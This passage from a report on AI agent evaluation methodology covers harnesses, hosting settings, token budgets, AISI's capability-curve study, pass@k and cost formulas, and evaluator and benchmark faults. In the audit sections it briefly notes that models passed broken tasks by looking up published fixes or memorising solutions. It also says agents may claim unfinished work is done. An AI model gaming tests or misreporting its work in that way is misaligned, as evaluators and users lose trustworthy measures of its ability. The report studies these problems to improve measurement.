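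HAL's best-known result came later, when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard using Claude Code. In this benchmark, the agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. The model had scored 42% with HAL's specialised harness, CORE-Agent, and it scored 78% in Claude Code. The HAL team checked Carlini's result and described it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting faults in the scoring raised the figure to 95%, but the first 36 points came from the change of harness. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a cost of $87 for Claude Code and $169 for CORE-Agent.

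Opus 4.1, unlike Opus 4.5, did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51% against 42% with Claude Code. The percentages imply 45 tasks and one run per setup, so the difference is four tasks and could easily be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is sixteen tasks, which chance would very rarely produce. The HAL team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have held back a stronger one.

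### Between the harness and the model

Two groups with identical harnesses can still test different systems, because "the model" is a service that someone hosts and configures.

Research programmes should first disclose the model's full version name and the run dates. The dates matter because HAL's engineers found providers that had replaced a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) without changing its name. Some services that resell access to many models also sent requests for the same model to copies stored at different numerical precision, which can affect the answers.

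Reasoning effort has no common unit. HAL's "high" setting gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens for reasoning, whereas OpenAI does not publish the equivalent number for its own setting. Higher effort also doesn't reliably improve accuracy, which stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. HAL's abstract says that higher effort *reduced* accuracy in most cases, but the 21 include ties, so this count doesn't support that claim.

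Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks its next token. The main one is temperature, and zero is the least random. Epoch AI found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in widely used test software. When it varied prompts and temperatures for one open model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs of a single setup, so the range isn't evidence that the prompt or temperature mattered. But GPQA Diamond isn't an agent test, and small differences might add up over a run of a hundred steps.

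The hosting provider can matter far more. Anyone with the hardware can serve an open-weight model, and Epoch AI sent the same questions to GLM-4.6 through many hosts, averaging four runs for each. The Decoder reads the chart as covering 15 providers, with scores from around 80% down to less than 40%. The low scores reflect hosting errors rather than worse reasoning by the model. Some hosts rejected requests, returned empty replies or cut answers short, and Epoch counted an error as a wrong answer if it persisted after three retries. In its published results, Epoch normally removes errors before reporting a score. The experiment therefore measures how reliable a host is, but a tester who never looked at the error log would have reported the score as the model's ability.

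Epoch says in one place that the choice of harness affects performance most, and in another that the choice of provider does. Both can be true, because the harness matters most in agent tests and the provider matters most for newly released open models, which providers often serve with bugs at first.

The last setting is the programming interface through which the harness calls the model. Epoch cites a 23-point difference that the Chinese developer MiniMax found on tau-bench between its own interface and OpenAI's older, widely copied Chat Completions interface. MiniMax (2025) explains that its M2 model reasons between tool calls and relies on that reasoning later, but that Chat Completions has no way to send the reasoning back. On Tau², a successor to tau-bench, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. On SWE-bench Verified the difference was only 2.2 points. A tester could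 use MiniMax's own service and still get the lower score if the harness failed to return the reasoning. Testers must therefore report whether the harness returned earlier reasoning to the model, as well as which interface they used.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

These results bear on a long-running disagreement about how to test agents. Supporters of a shared harness want to compare models, and they argue that if only the model changes, any difference in score must come from the model. They add that anyone who adapts a harness to each model will be tempted to adjust it until the benchmark score rises. ARC Prize also favours a shared harness because it believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface.

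The first argument for tailored harnesses is that they better reflect how models are used. Few customers run a model in a stripped-down loop, and developers increasingly train models to work with their own products. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps, so a harness that discards this reasoning tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. When an evaluation is meant to measure what a system could do, including any dangerous capabilities, OpenAI regards avoidable weakness in the harness as a measurement failure.

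The main objection to a shared harness is that it holds back some systems more than others. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, provided evidence for this objection while defending a shared harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS tested every model in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and then retested three OpenAI models in Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's own figure |
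|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads the smallest model in its family by 13 points in Terminus-2, but by fewer than three in Codex. The order of the companies also changes, with Opus 4.6 six points ahead of GPT-5.4 in the shared harness but four points behind in the developers' own figures. Those two comparisons may differ in more than the harness, since CAIS hid the human repairs and blocked access to GitHub. Even so, using the same harness for every model clearly does not make it neutral. HAL's design assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, and its team began to reconsider that design after the Claude Code result.

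If each developer uses its own tailored harness, a difference in score may reflect how long the engineers worked on the harness. Some harness features also change the task. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs, and Astra built maze solvers and search tools for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of model and tools.

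A shared harness suits a controlled comparison, and the strongest credible harness suits a claim about capability. But two models can rank differently in different harnesses, so a claim that one is better than the other needs to name the harness, and a buyer needs the result for the harness they will use. Testing in a small set of harnesses chosen in advance is better than relying on either kind alone, because it shows whether the ranking holds. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result, and Epoch AI has added Claude Code and Codex alongside its own loop. Testing in more than one harness can be expensive. Astra's best runs in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses cost about $45,000 in total. A group that can afford only one harness should at least run a sample of tasks in the developer's own.

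### What a harness statement needs

The experiments suggest a minimum. A reader needs:

- the harness's name and exact version, with any changes the testers made;
- the full system prompt, including any worked examples and where they came from;
- the tools, and any limits on how much of their output the model receives;
- the control loop, with any sub-agents and the models behind them;
- what the model receives from earlier steps, including whether its reasoning is kept and when the harness truncates or compacts;
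- what triggers a retry, and whether a retry restarts the task;
- the stopping rule, and what happens to unfinished work;
- the model's full version name, run dates, reasoning effort, sampling settings, host and interface.

Most details of the harness and model settings fit on one page. Snorkel AI, a data company, includes some of them in each row of a leaderboard, where an entry might read "Kimi K2.5, Claude Code 2.1.44, high effort". Epoch AI also provides a dated list of changes and says whether it expects each one to affect scores.

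A page like this is often enough to judge a claim, but it can't fully replace the code. HAL's table described the faulty TAU-bench harness as a "task-specific agent with in-context examples". That was accurate, but no reader could have guessed from it that the examples came from the test. Likewise, a description of the ARC-AGI-3 harness could say that it carries forward the model's notes without mentioning that it drops messages beyond 175,000 characters. Authors describe what they think is important, and in both cases the problem was a detail that hadn't seemed important. But code leaves out discarded settings, and it is of little use unless the testers identify the revision they ran. Epoch AI once described its published task definitions as "extremely close" to the code behind its scores, and planned to link each run to an exact revision.

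Testers who use a commercial harness may have no right to publish its code. They can still give the version number and release the run records, which show what the model received at each step. Others can use the version number to repeat the test only while the vendor keeps that version available.

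## The budget: tokens, time, money and attempts

The SWE-bench team allowed GPT-5 mini 250 steps and $3 per task, but all 500 tasks cost a total of only $18, or less than four cents each. Readers need to know both the budget allowed and the budget used to tell whether the limit constrained the agent. Here the money limit was about 80 times the average cost, so it probably did not lower the leaderboard score, although a few hard tasks may still have run out of steps.

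### Units of budget

Tokens come closest to measuring how much work a model does, but the same cap leaves some models far more room than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models with effectively no token limit and found that average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. A cap of 8,000 tokens would rarely affect Gemini-3-Flash but would often cut off Qwen-3.6-Plus. A model can also use more tokens and score lower. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing circuit layouts, GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48, while GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75.

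A limit on steps is easy to enforce but a poor guide to token use. Most harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model at every step, so later steps use more tokens than earlier ones. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 240,000 tokens over 15 steps and 930,000 over 30, almost four times as many for twice the steps. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, raising the limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

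Elapsed time depends on the speed of the machines and on how much work happens in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues cut the duration of an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading runs over many machines, without changing the amount of model work. Elapsed time can also shrink within a single run if the harness starts several sub-agents at once, so "one hour" may cover ten hours of model work.

Buyers care about cost in dollars, which also puts models that use tokens differently on one scale. But prices change, and providers can charge different amounts for the same model. Prices also vary widely between models. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 10 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because prices change, a report that gives a cost in dollars should also give the date of the prices. If it includes token counts by type, readers can recalculate the cost at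 current prices.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can build cheap tools to do their work, shows how short a full budget statement can be. Each run gets 10 hours on one specified graphics processor and 5 million tokens, including tokens used when the agent calls its own model. An output token counts as two fresh input tokens, and a cached input token counts as a tenth of a fresh one. Without these weights, "5 million tokens" would be ambiguous, because other groups count cached tokens in full or leave them out. The agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point, which is worth reporting because an agent that knows its limit can pace itself.

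### From cost control to capability curves

Researchers first worried about budgets because agents could become more accurate simply by spending more. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three published agents with very simple alternatives on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. One alternative, "warming", asked the model again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times and with slightly more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best published agent. Of the published agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more.

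The 2024 paper "AI Agents That Matter" concluded that evaluations must control for cost, even when the expense itself doesn't matter, because retrying can raise accuracy without any improvement in an agent's design. The evidence came from small tasks that included example tests, and the researchers said that elaborate agents might be worth their cost on harder work such as SWE-bench. They also noted that measuring cost in dollars is more useful to buyers than to scientists, who need a measure that stays the same over time.

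The same Princeton group later built HAL, which tracks the cost of every run. Others combined accuracy and cost in a single figure. By 2026 there was a second worry, that testers might be spending too little to find out what newer models could do. Reporting a *capability curve*, which gives the score at every budget up to some maximum, would address both worries. Readers could compare two agents at equal cost and see whether either would gain from a larger budget.

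*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. It found that 69% stated no token budget, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost cap. Some testers may not have set these limits, but readers can't tell whether a limit was absent or just unreported.

### The AISI study

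McFadyen and most of her colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The team tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Every model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions. All runs used the same simple ReAct harness, which compacted the conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens.

An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In the condition without feedback, it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In the condition with feedback, it received a verdict of correct or incorrect (or, on the medical benchmark, the number of points earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A judging model stopped runs in which the agent kept submitting the same answer.

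The team added results from two cybersecurity suites that AISI had run earlier, also with five runs per task. One has 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The CTF runs covered ten models and the network attack runs covered five. Some of these models were not in the main experiment, and the agents always received feedback, so the team used these results only to draw curves.

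For each main benchmark, the team estimated the budget that published evaluations usually allow and measured how much the score rose between that budget and the team's own cap. It called a curve flat if the score at the cap was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Curves at the cap |
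|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Two oldest models flat, most newer ones rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Mostly flat, but only beyond the usual budget |
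| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All flat within the usual budget |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 | – | 50 million | – | All ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – | Three of five models still rising |

Results vary widely between models on the two benchmarks with large averages (±11.0 points on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam). On The Last Ones, two curves are flat, probably because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

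The gain of 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench came with a budget increase of only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, so it is reasonable to describe the curves as still rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by 10 million. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could misjudge how much budgets matter in software engineering.

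Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more answers after the first raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such feedback is realistic where software can check the answer, as with code or formal proofs, but less so for open-ended expert questions. Feedback therefore helped most on the benchmark where a real user would be least able to provide it.

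The scoring was also generous. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if an agent without feedback later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the team scored only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

Newer models gained more from large budgets mainly because they solved tasks that older models could not, and solved them more consistently. They did not reliably use fewer tokens. A low budget cap can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

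The team states several limits. It used one harness and deliberately simple methods, so it regards its results as a conservative lower bound. A curve that is flat in this setup might rise in another. FrontierMath contributed only twelve tasks, from a public set that newer models may have seen in training. The judging model that stopped repetitive runs may have been stricter on some benchmarks. The team ran only subsets of tasks, so its scores on the main benchmarks are not directly comparable with published ones.

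### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time that a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long costs an agent five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, but these grow faster than the fitted power allows.)

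Suppose an hour-long task needs a million tokens and token use grows in proportion to the time a human would need. An agent capped at 2.5 million tokens would fail every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is, but could still make a full attempt at shorter ones. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

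The token cap therefore also affects time horizons, which AISI measures on cyber tasks at 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the horizon at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14.

Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower. AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months covered a longer period, starting in late 2024, so the budget explains only part of the difference between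 that estimate and 40 to 50 days.

AISI appears to have obtained the low-budget horizons by ignoring successes that came after 2.5 million tokens, rather than by limiting agents to 2.5 million. An agent with plenty of budget may explore first and finish late. Greenblatt (2026) makes this point about similar METR curves in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He thinks those curves understate what agents could do if testers tuned them for a low budget. If the same is true of AISI's curves, the gap between the horizons at the two budgets is smaller than it looks. The effect on the 60% figure is harder to predict, because it depends on whether newer or older models would adapt better to a tight limit.

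Greenblatt's main argument is that rising token use brings agents closer to being uneconomic only if they are spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Agents may instead be using more tokens because they now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. He illustrates the distinction with invented data. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this distinction may not be quite the right one. Ord had noticed that the most cost-effective budget for newer models can be more expensive even per hour of human work replaced. Programmes can help settle the matter by reporting human time or cost for each task next to the agent's cost.

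### When a score is a lower bound

In AISI's curves, a task counts as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so the score cannot fall as the token budget grows. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would very probably have produced more successes, and the published score is a lower bound on what the same setup could achieve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with the security company Irregular, in which agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A report with a 10-million-token cap would have listed these tasks as failures.

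The guarantee holds only for this way of counting. If testers run the agent separately at each budget and score its final work, more budget can lower the score. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. The median result held steady or improved with each increase in time in only 23 of 40 combinations of model and competition. Each median came from five successful runs, so some of the declines are probably due to chance, but they are common enough to make a ranking at one time limit doubtful.

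A larger budget can also change the conclusion. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), an agent writes tasks that should be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, although the two sets of runs also differed in some smaller respects. The extra time let the agent test its drafts on the other model, which is the only way to find out how difficult they are, and adjust them. The agent's strongest group of tasks also changed, so the 45-minute test alone would have misled readers about its relative strengths as well as its overall ability.

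### One long run or several short ones

A budget of ten million tokens allows one long run or ten runs of a million tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues used their stored runs to compare the two, counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs solved it. At each benchmark's cap, the split raised the average score from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. It added only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on Terminal-Bench, where an agent has to do a lot of work before it can succeed. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

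The higher figures apply only if someone can recognise the right answer among the ten. A patient with ten different pieces of medical advice can't do that, so the HealthBench figure does not reflect what a patient would experience.

For tasks with a continuous score, such as packing shapes tightly or making code faster, the best way to divide a budget can lie between one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured progress on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. It compared the agents with a baseline of independent attempts. If one group makes *n* attempts and another makes *m*, the odds that the best attempt comes from the first group are *n* to *m*, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. The four agents often improved faster than this baseline at first but fell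 below it as their sessions grew longer.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that testers should start a new session once the old one improves more slowly than independent attempts would. On a shape-packing task with 100 million tokens, this rule gave three sessions, which beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. Those margins correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The rule also beat both extremes on a machine-learning benchmark, but two cases are not enough to recommend it in general. A report should at least state how many runs shared the total budget, how much each could use and how the testers chose the final answer.

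### Repeated attempts and cost per success

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, three simple formulas follow:

- The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Papers call this pass@*k*.
- The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ.
- The expected cost per success is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the average cost of an attempt.

If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, the expected cost per success is $10/0.3, or about $33. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%, and the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

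The $33 figure applies only if the user stops at the first success, which requires a way to recognise it. A user who always pays for all five attempts spends $50 for an 83.2% chance of completing the task, or about $60 per completed task.

These formulas apply to one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average success rate into them can give badly wrong answers. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains that pass@*k* for a benchmark is the average of each task's own value. Suppose an agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Putting its 30% average into the formula gives an 83.2% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but the correct figure is 30%. Its chance of succeeding in all five attempts is also 30%. Readers need results for each task to know whether an agent's successes are concentrated in this way.

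Researchers usually estimate pass@*k* from stored runs. If *c* of *n* runs at a task succeeded, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that *k* runs drawn from the stored ones include at least one success. *Towards LLM-based Root Cause Analysis of Hardware Design Failures* (2025) sets out the formula. With three successes in ten runs and *k* = 5, it gives 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives 83.2%, which is too low on average because 30% is only an estimate of the true success rate. Anyone with the number of runs and successes for each task can calculate pass@*k* for any *k* up to *n*.

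Cost per success depends on whether failed attempts are included. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the average cost of an attempt by the success rate, which makes the cost infinite for a task the agent never solves. *SkillJuror* (2026) also includes failures, dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates cost only over completed runs and reports the cost of failures separately. Its median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and its median completed run used 81,510. If these medians were averages and 30% of runs succeeded, each success would take about 506,000 input tokens, roughly six times the figure for completed runs alone. Either figure is legitimate if labelled, but a buyer needs the one that includes failures.

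The formula *c*/*p* also assumes that testers run every attempt to its end. *h1* (2026), which concerns automated theorem proving, gives an example of how parallel attempts can save money. Each attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding at a cost of $1, a 10% chance of succeeding at $100 and a 10% chance of failing at $100. The average cost is $20.80 and the success rate is 90%, so the cost per success is about $23. If testers run two attempts in parallel and stop both at the first success, the success rate rises to 99% and the cost per success falls to about $10, because when one attempt would have cost $100, the other usually succeeds first at $1.

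The choice of cost measure can change how models rank. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 trials at each of its business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at about 13 cents, but came third when the researchers divided total cost by the number of tasks solved in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second. A business would choose by the first measure if it can retry cheaply and by the second if it can't tolerate a failure.

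### Whether full curves cost too much

One objection to capability curves is that they are expensive to produce. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a cyber run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI also found that success rose with the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last.

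The expense of a curve, however, comes from its largest budget, because testers who record when each success occurred can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs, as AISI did. Greenblatt's caution about the low-budget end still applies. Testers can also save money by extending only the runs that reached the limit. In AISI's runs with feedback, 13.2% ran out of tokens on Terminal-Bench and only 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even a group that can afford only one modest budget can publish the percentage of its runs that ran out, at no extra cost.

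AISI wants to find a *minimum informative budget*, the point at which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve new tasks, but it is still working out how to define this. Cost per success is another guide. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as runs that will fail keep using tokens. The lowest point is a sensible limit for a buyer, but it is less suitable for assessing dangerous capabilities, since a determined attacker might be willing to pay more.

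Testers can also stop runs that are unlikely to improve. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a rule that compares a run's expected gains with the resources needed to continue it. Compared with full runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on another. They tested it by replaying stored results, so it still needs testing in a live evaluation. Any programme that uses such a rule should publish it, because the rule can lower scores slightly and may affect some models more than others.

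Forecasting from runs with smaller budgets is the most ambitious option, and the evidence for it is mixed. Zheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 60% of the budget on one benchmark and the first 8 of 12 hours on the other. Their forecasts of later average scores had a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 for assuming no further change. That improvement is modest, and the forecasts extrapolated less than twofold, whereas AISI's budgets differ by a factor of twenty.

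*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) took on a harder problem, asking language models to forecast final scores from the first 20% of each run. The start of a single run was little help in predicting how that run would end. With several runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 forecast the median final score about as well as a simple statistical baseline. They beat the baselines at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a correlation of about 0.7 against 0.54 for the best baseline. For now, such forecasts are more useful for deciding which tasks should get a larger budget than for replacing full runs.

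## The evaluator: who or what decides that a task was done

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 78% to 95% when the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team corrected faults in the scoring. The agent's work had not changed, but the evaluator had been failing good work. Evaluators also pass work that doesn't do the task, and a published score can contain both errors.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of its tasks, and the evaluator wrongly fails a share *f* of the good work and wrongly passes a share *g* of the bad. The published score will average *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*. If the agent succeeds at 30% of tasks, and the evaluator fails 5% of good work and passes 10% of bad work, the score will be 35.5%. A reader who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate with (score − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*), which gives 30% here. A single figure for agreement with human reviewers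 doesn't allow this, because an evaluator that passes everything will agree with careful reviewers 90% of the time if 90% of the work in the sample is good.

### Test code, judging models, proof checkers and experts

*Test code* runs the agent's work and compares the result with the expected one. It costs little to run and usually gives the same work the same mark. But in benchmarks built from real software projects, the developers wrote the tests to check one particular repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In a SymPy task, the tests cover three problems that the developers fixed at once, but the task description covers only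 one of them.

Tests can also impose conditions beyond correctness. On FrontierMath, a model submits its answer as a short Python function. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that function may run for at most 30 seconds, so a correct but slow calculation gets no credit. A report should give the tests' version, time limits, tolerances and any known faults, and state whether the agent could read or change the tests.

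A *judging model* is a language model that marks the agent's work against written instructions, often a rubric that lists what earns points. It can mark essays, research plans and other work with no single right answer. It may reward confident or lengthy writing, and it may pass unfinished work because the agent claims to have finished. Two judging models can disagree often enough to change which system comes first. Readers need the judge's full version name, its prompt and rubric, a list of the material it was given, and its rates of false passes and false failures on a sample that people also marked. The material matters because a judge can't detect copying from the final answer alone, but may be swayed by the agent's explanations if it is given those too.

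A *formal proof checker*, such as Lean, verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It very rarely accepts an invalid proof, but it can't tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. A checker also gives no credit for a correct argument that the agent failed to formalise. A report should include the exact formal statement, who wrote it, the versions of the checker and its library, and any assumptions that the proof takes for granted. (The same facts matter when a laboratory announces a machine-checked proof of a new theorem.)

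*Expert judgement* covers the widest range of work and is the hardest to repeat. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI models. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

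*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger evidence that experts disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. (These figures are consistent if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and rejects half of those the other accepted.) A report that relies on experts should therefore state how many there were, their qualifications and instructions, how long they spent, whether they knew that an AI had done the work, and how closely their marks agreed before discussion.

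### Audits of tests and answers

OpenAI and Epoch AI have audited three widely used benchmarks. The auditors chose the items in different ways, so the percentage from each audit is easy to misquote.

| Benchmark | Who audited | Items examined | Faulty items | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per task | 138 of 500, which the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 82 (59.4% of those examined) | At least 16.4% |
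| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | OpenAI, with AI agents and a researcher's final judgement | 286 of 731, which an automated filter had flagged | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | OpenAI, with five engineers per task | The same 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath, early check | Epoch AI, with second reviewers | A random subsample | About 1 in 20 | About 5% |
| FrontierMath, 2026 | Epoch AI, with an AI-assisted review followed by a human one | The full set of 350 | 147 | 42% |

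The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to occur. OpenAI found that 49 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests that required the repair to be written in one particular way, 26 had tests for features that the description left out, and seven had other problems. An agent that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest progress.

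OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 tasks. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept some solutions, but they may also accept bad ones. An audit that starts from failures will mostly find errors that lowered scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a similar case, in which testing GPT-5.2 on the hardest FrontierMath problems exposed faults in two of them, and every correction gave a model credit it had not received. To find false passes, auditors also have to check a sample of successes.

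The "about 30%" figure for SWE-bench Pro comes from two different counts. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that agents and engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks, and the engineers called more of them broken. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' chosen fault category in 74% of cases. The engineers formed their own view first but could then consult the automated analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

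Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, or about 587 of 731. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so those models must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. The models may also have guessed what unfair tests required or, as Cursor observed, looked up the published repair. The audit can't be used to calculate what the scores should have been.

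After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its models compete on this benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified, so it has a stake in which tests people trust. But the tasks are public, so others can check its examples, and it presented evidence that models, including its own GPT-5.2, had memorised solutions.

The two FrontierMath figures differ by more than chance or sampling could plausibly explain. Epoch AI drew its early subsample at random, which protects against a biased choice of problems but not against reviewers who overlook mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The 42% may include errors less serious than "fatal" ones, so the figures may not all measure the same thing. Even so, the original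 estimate was far too low, and outsiders could not have known, because only twelve of the problems are public.

### Scoring an agent that cheats

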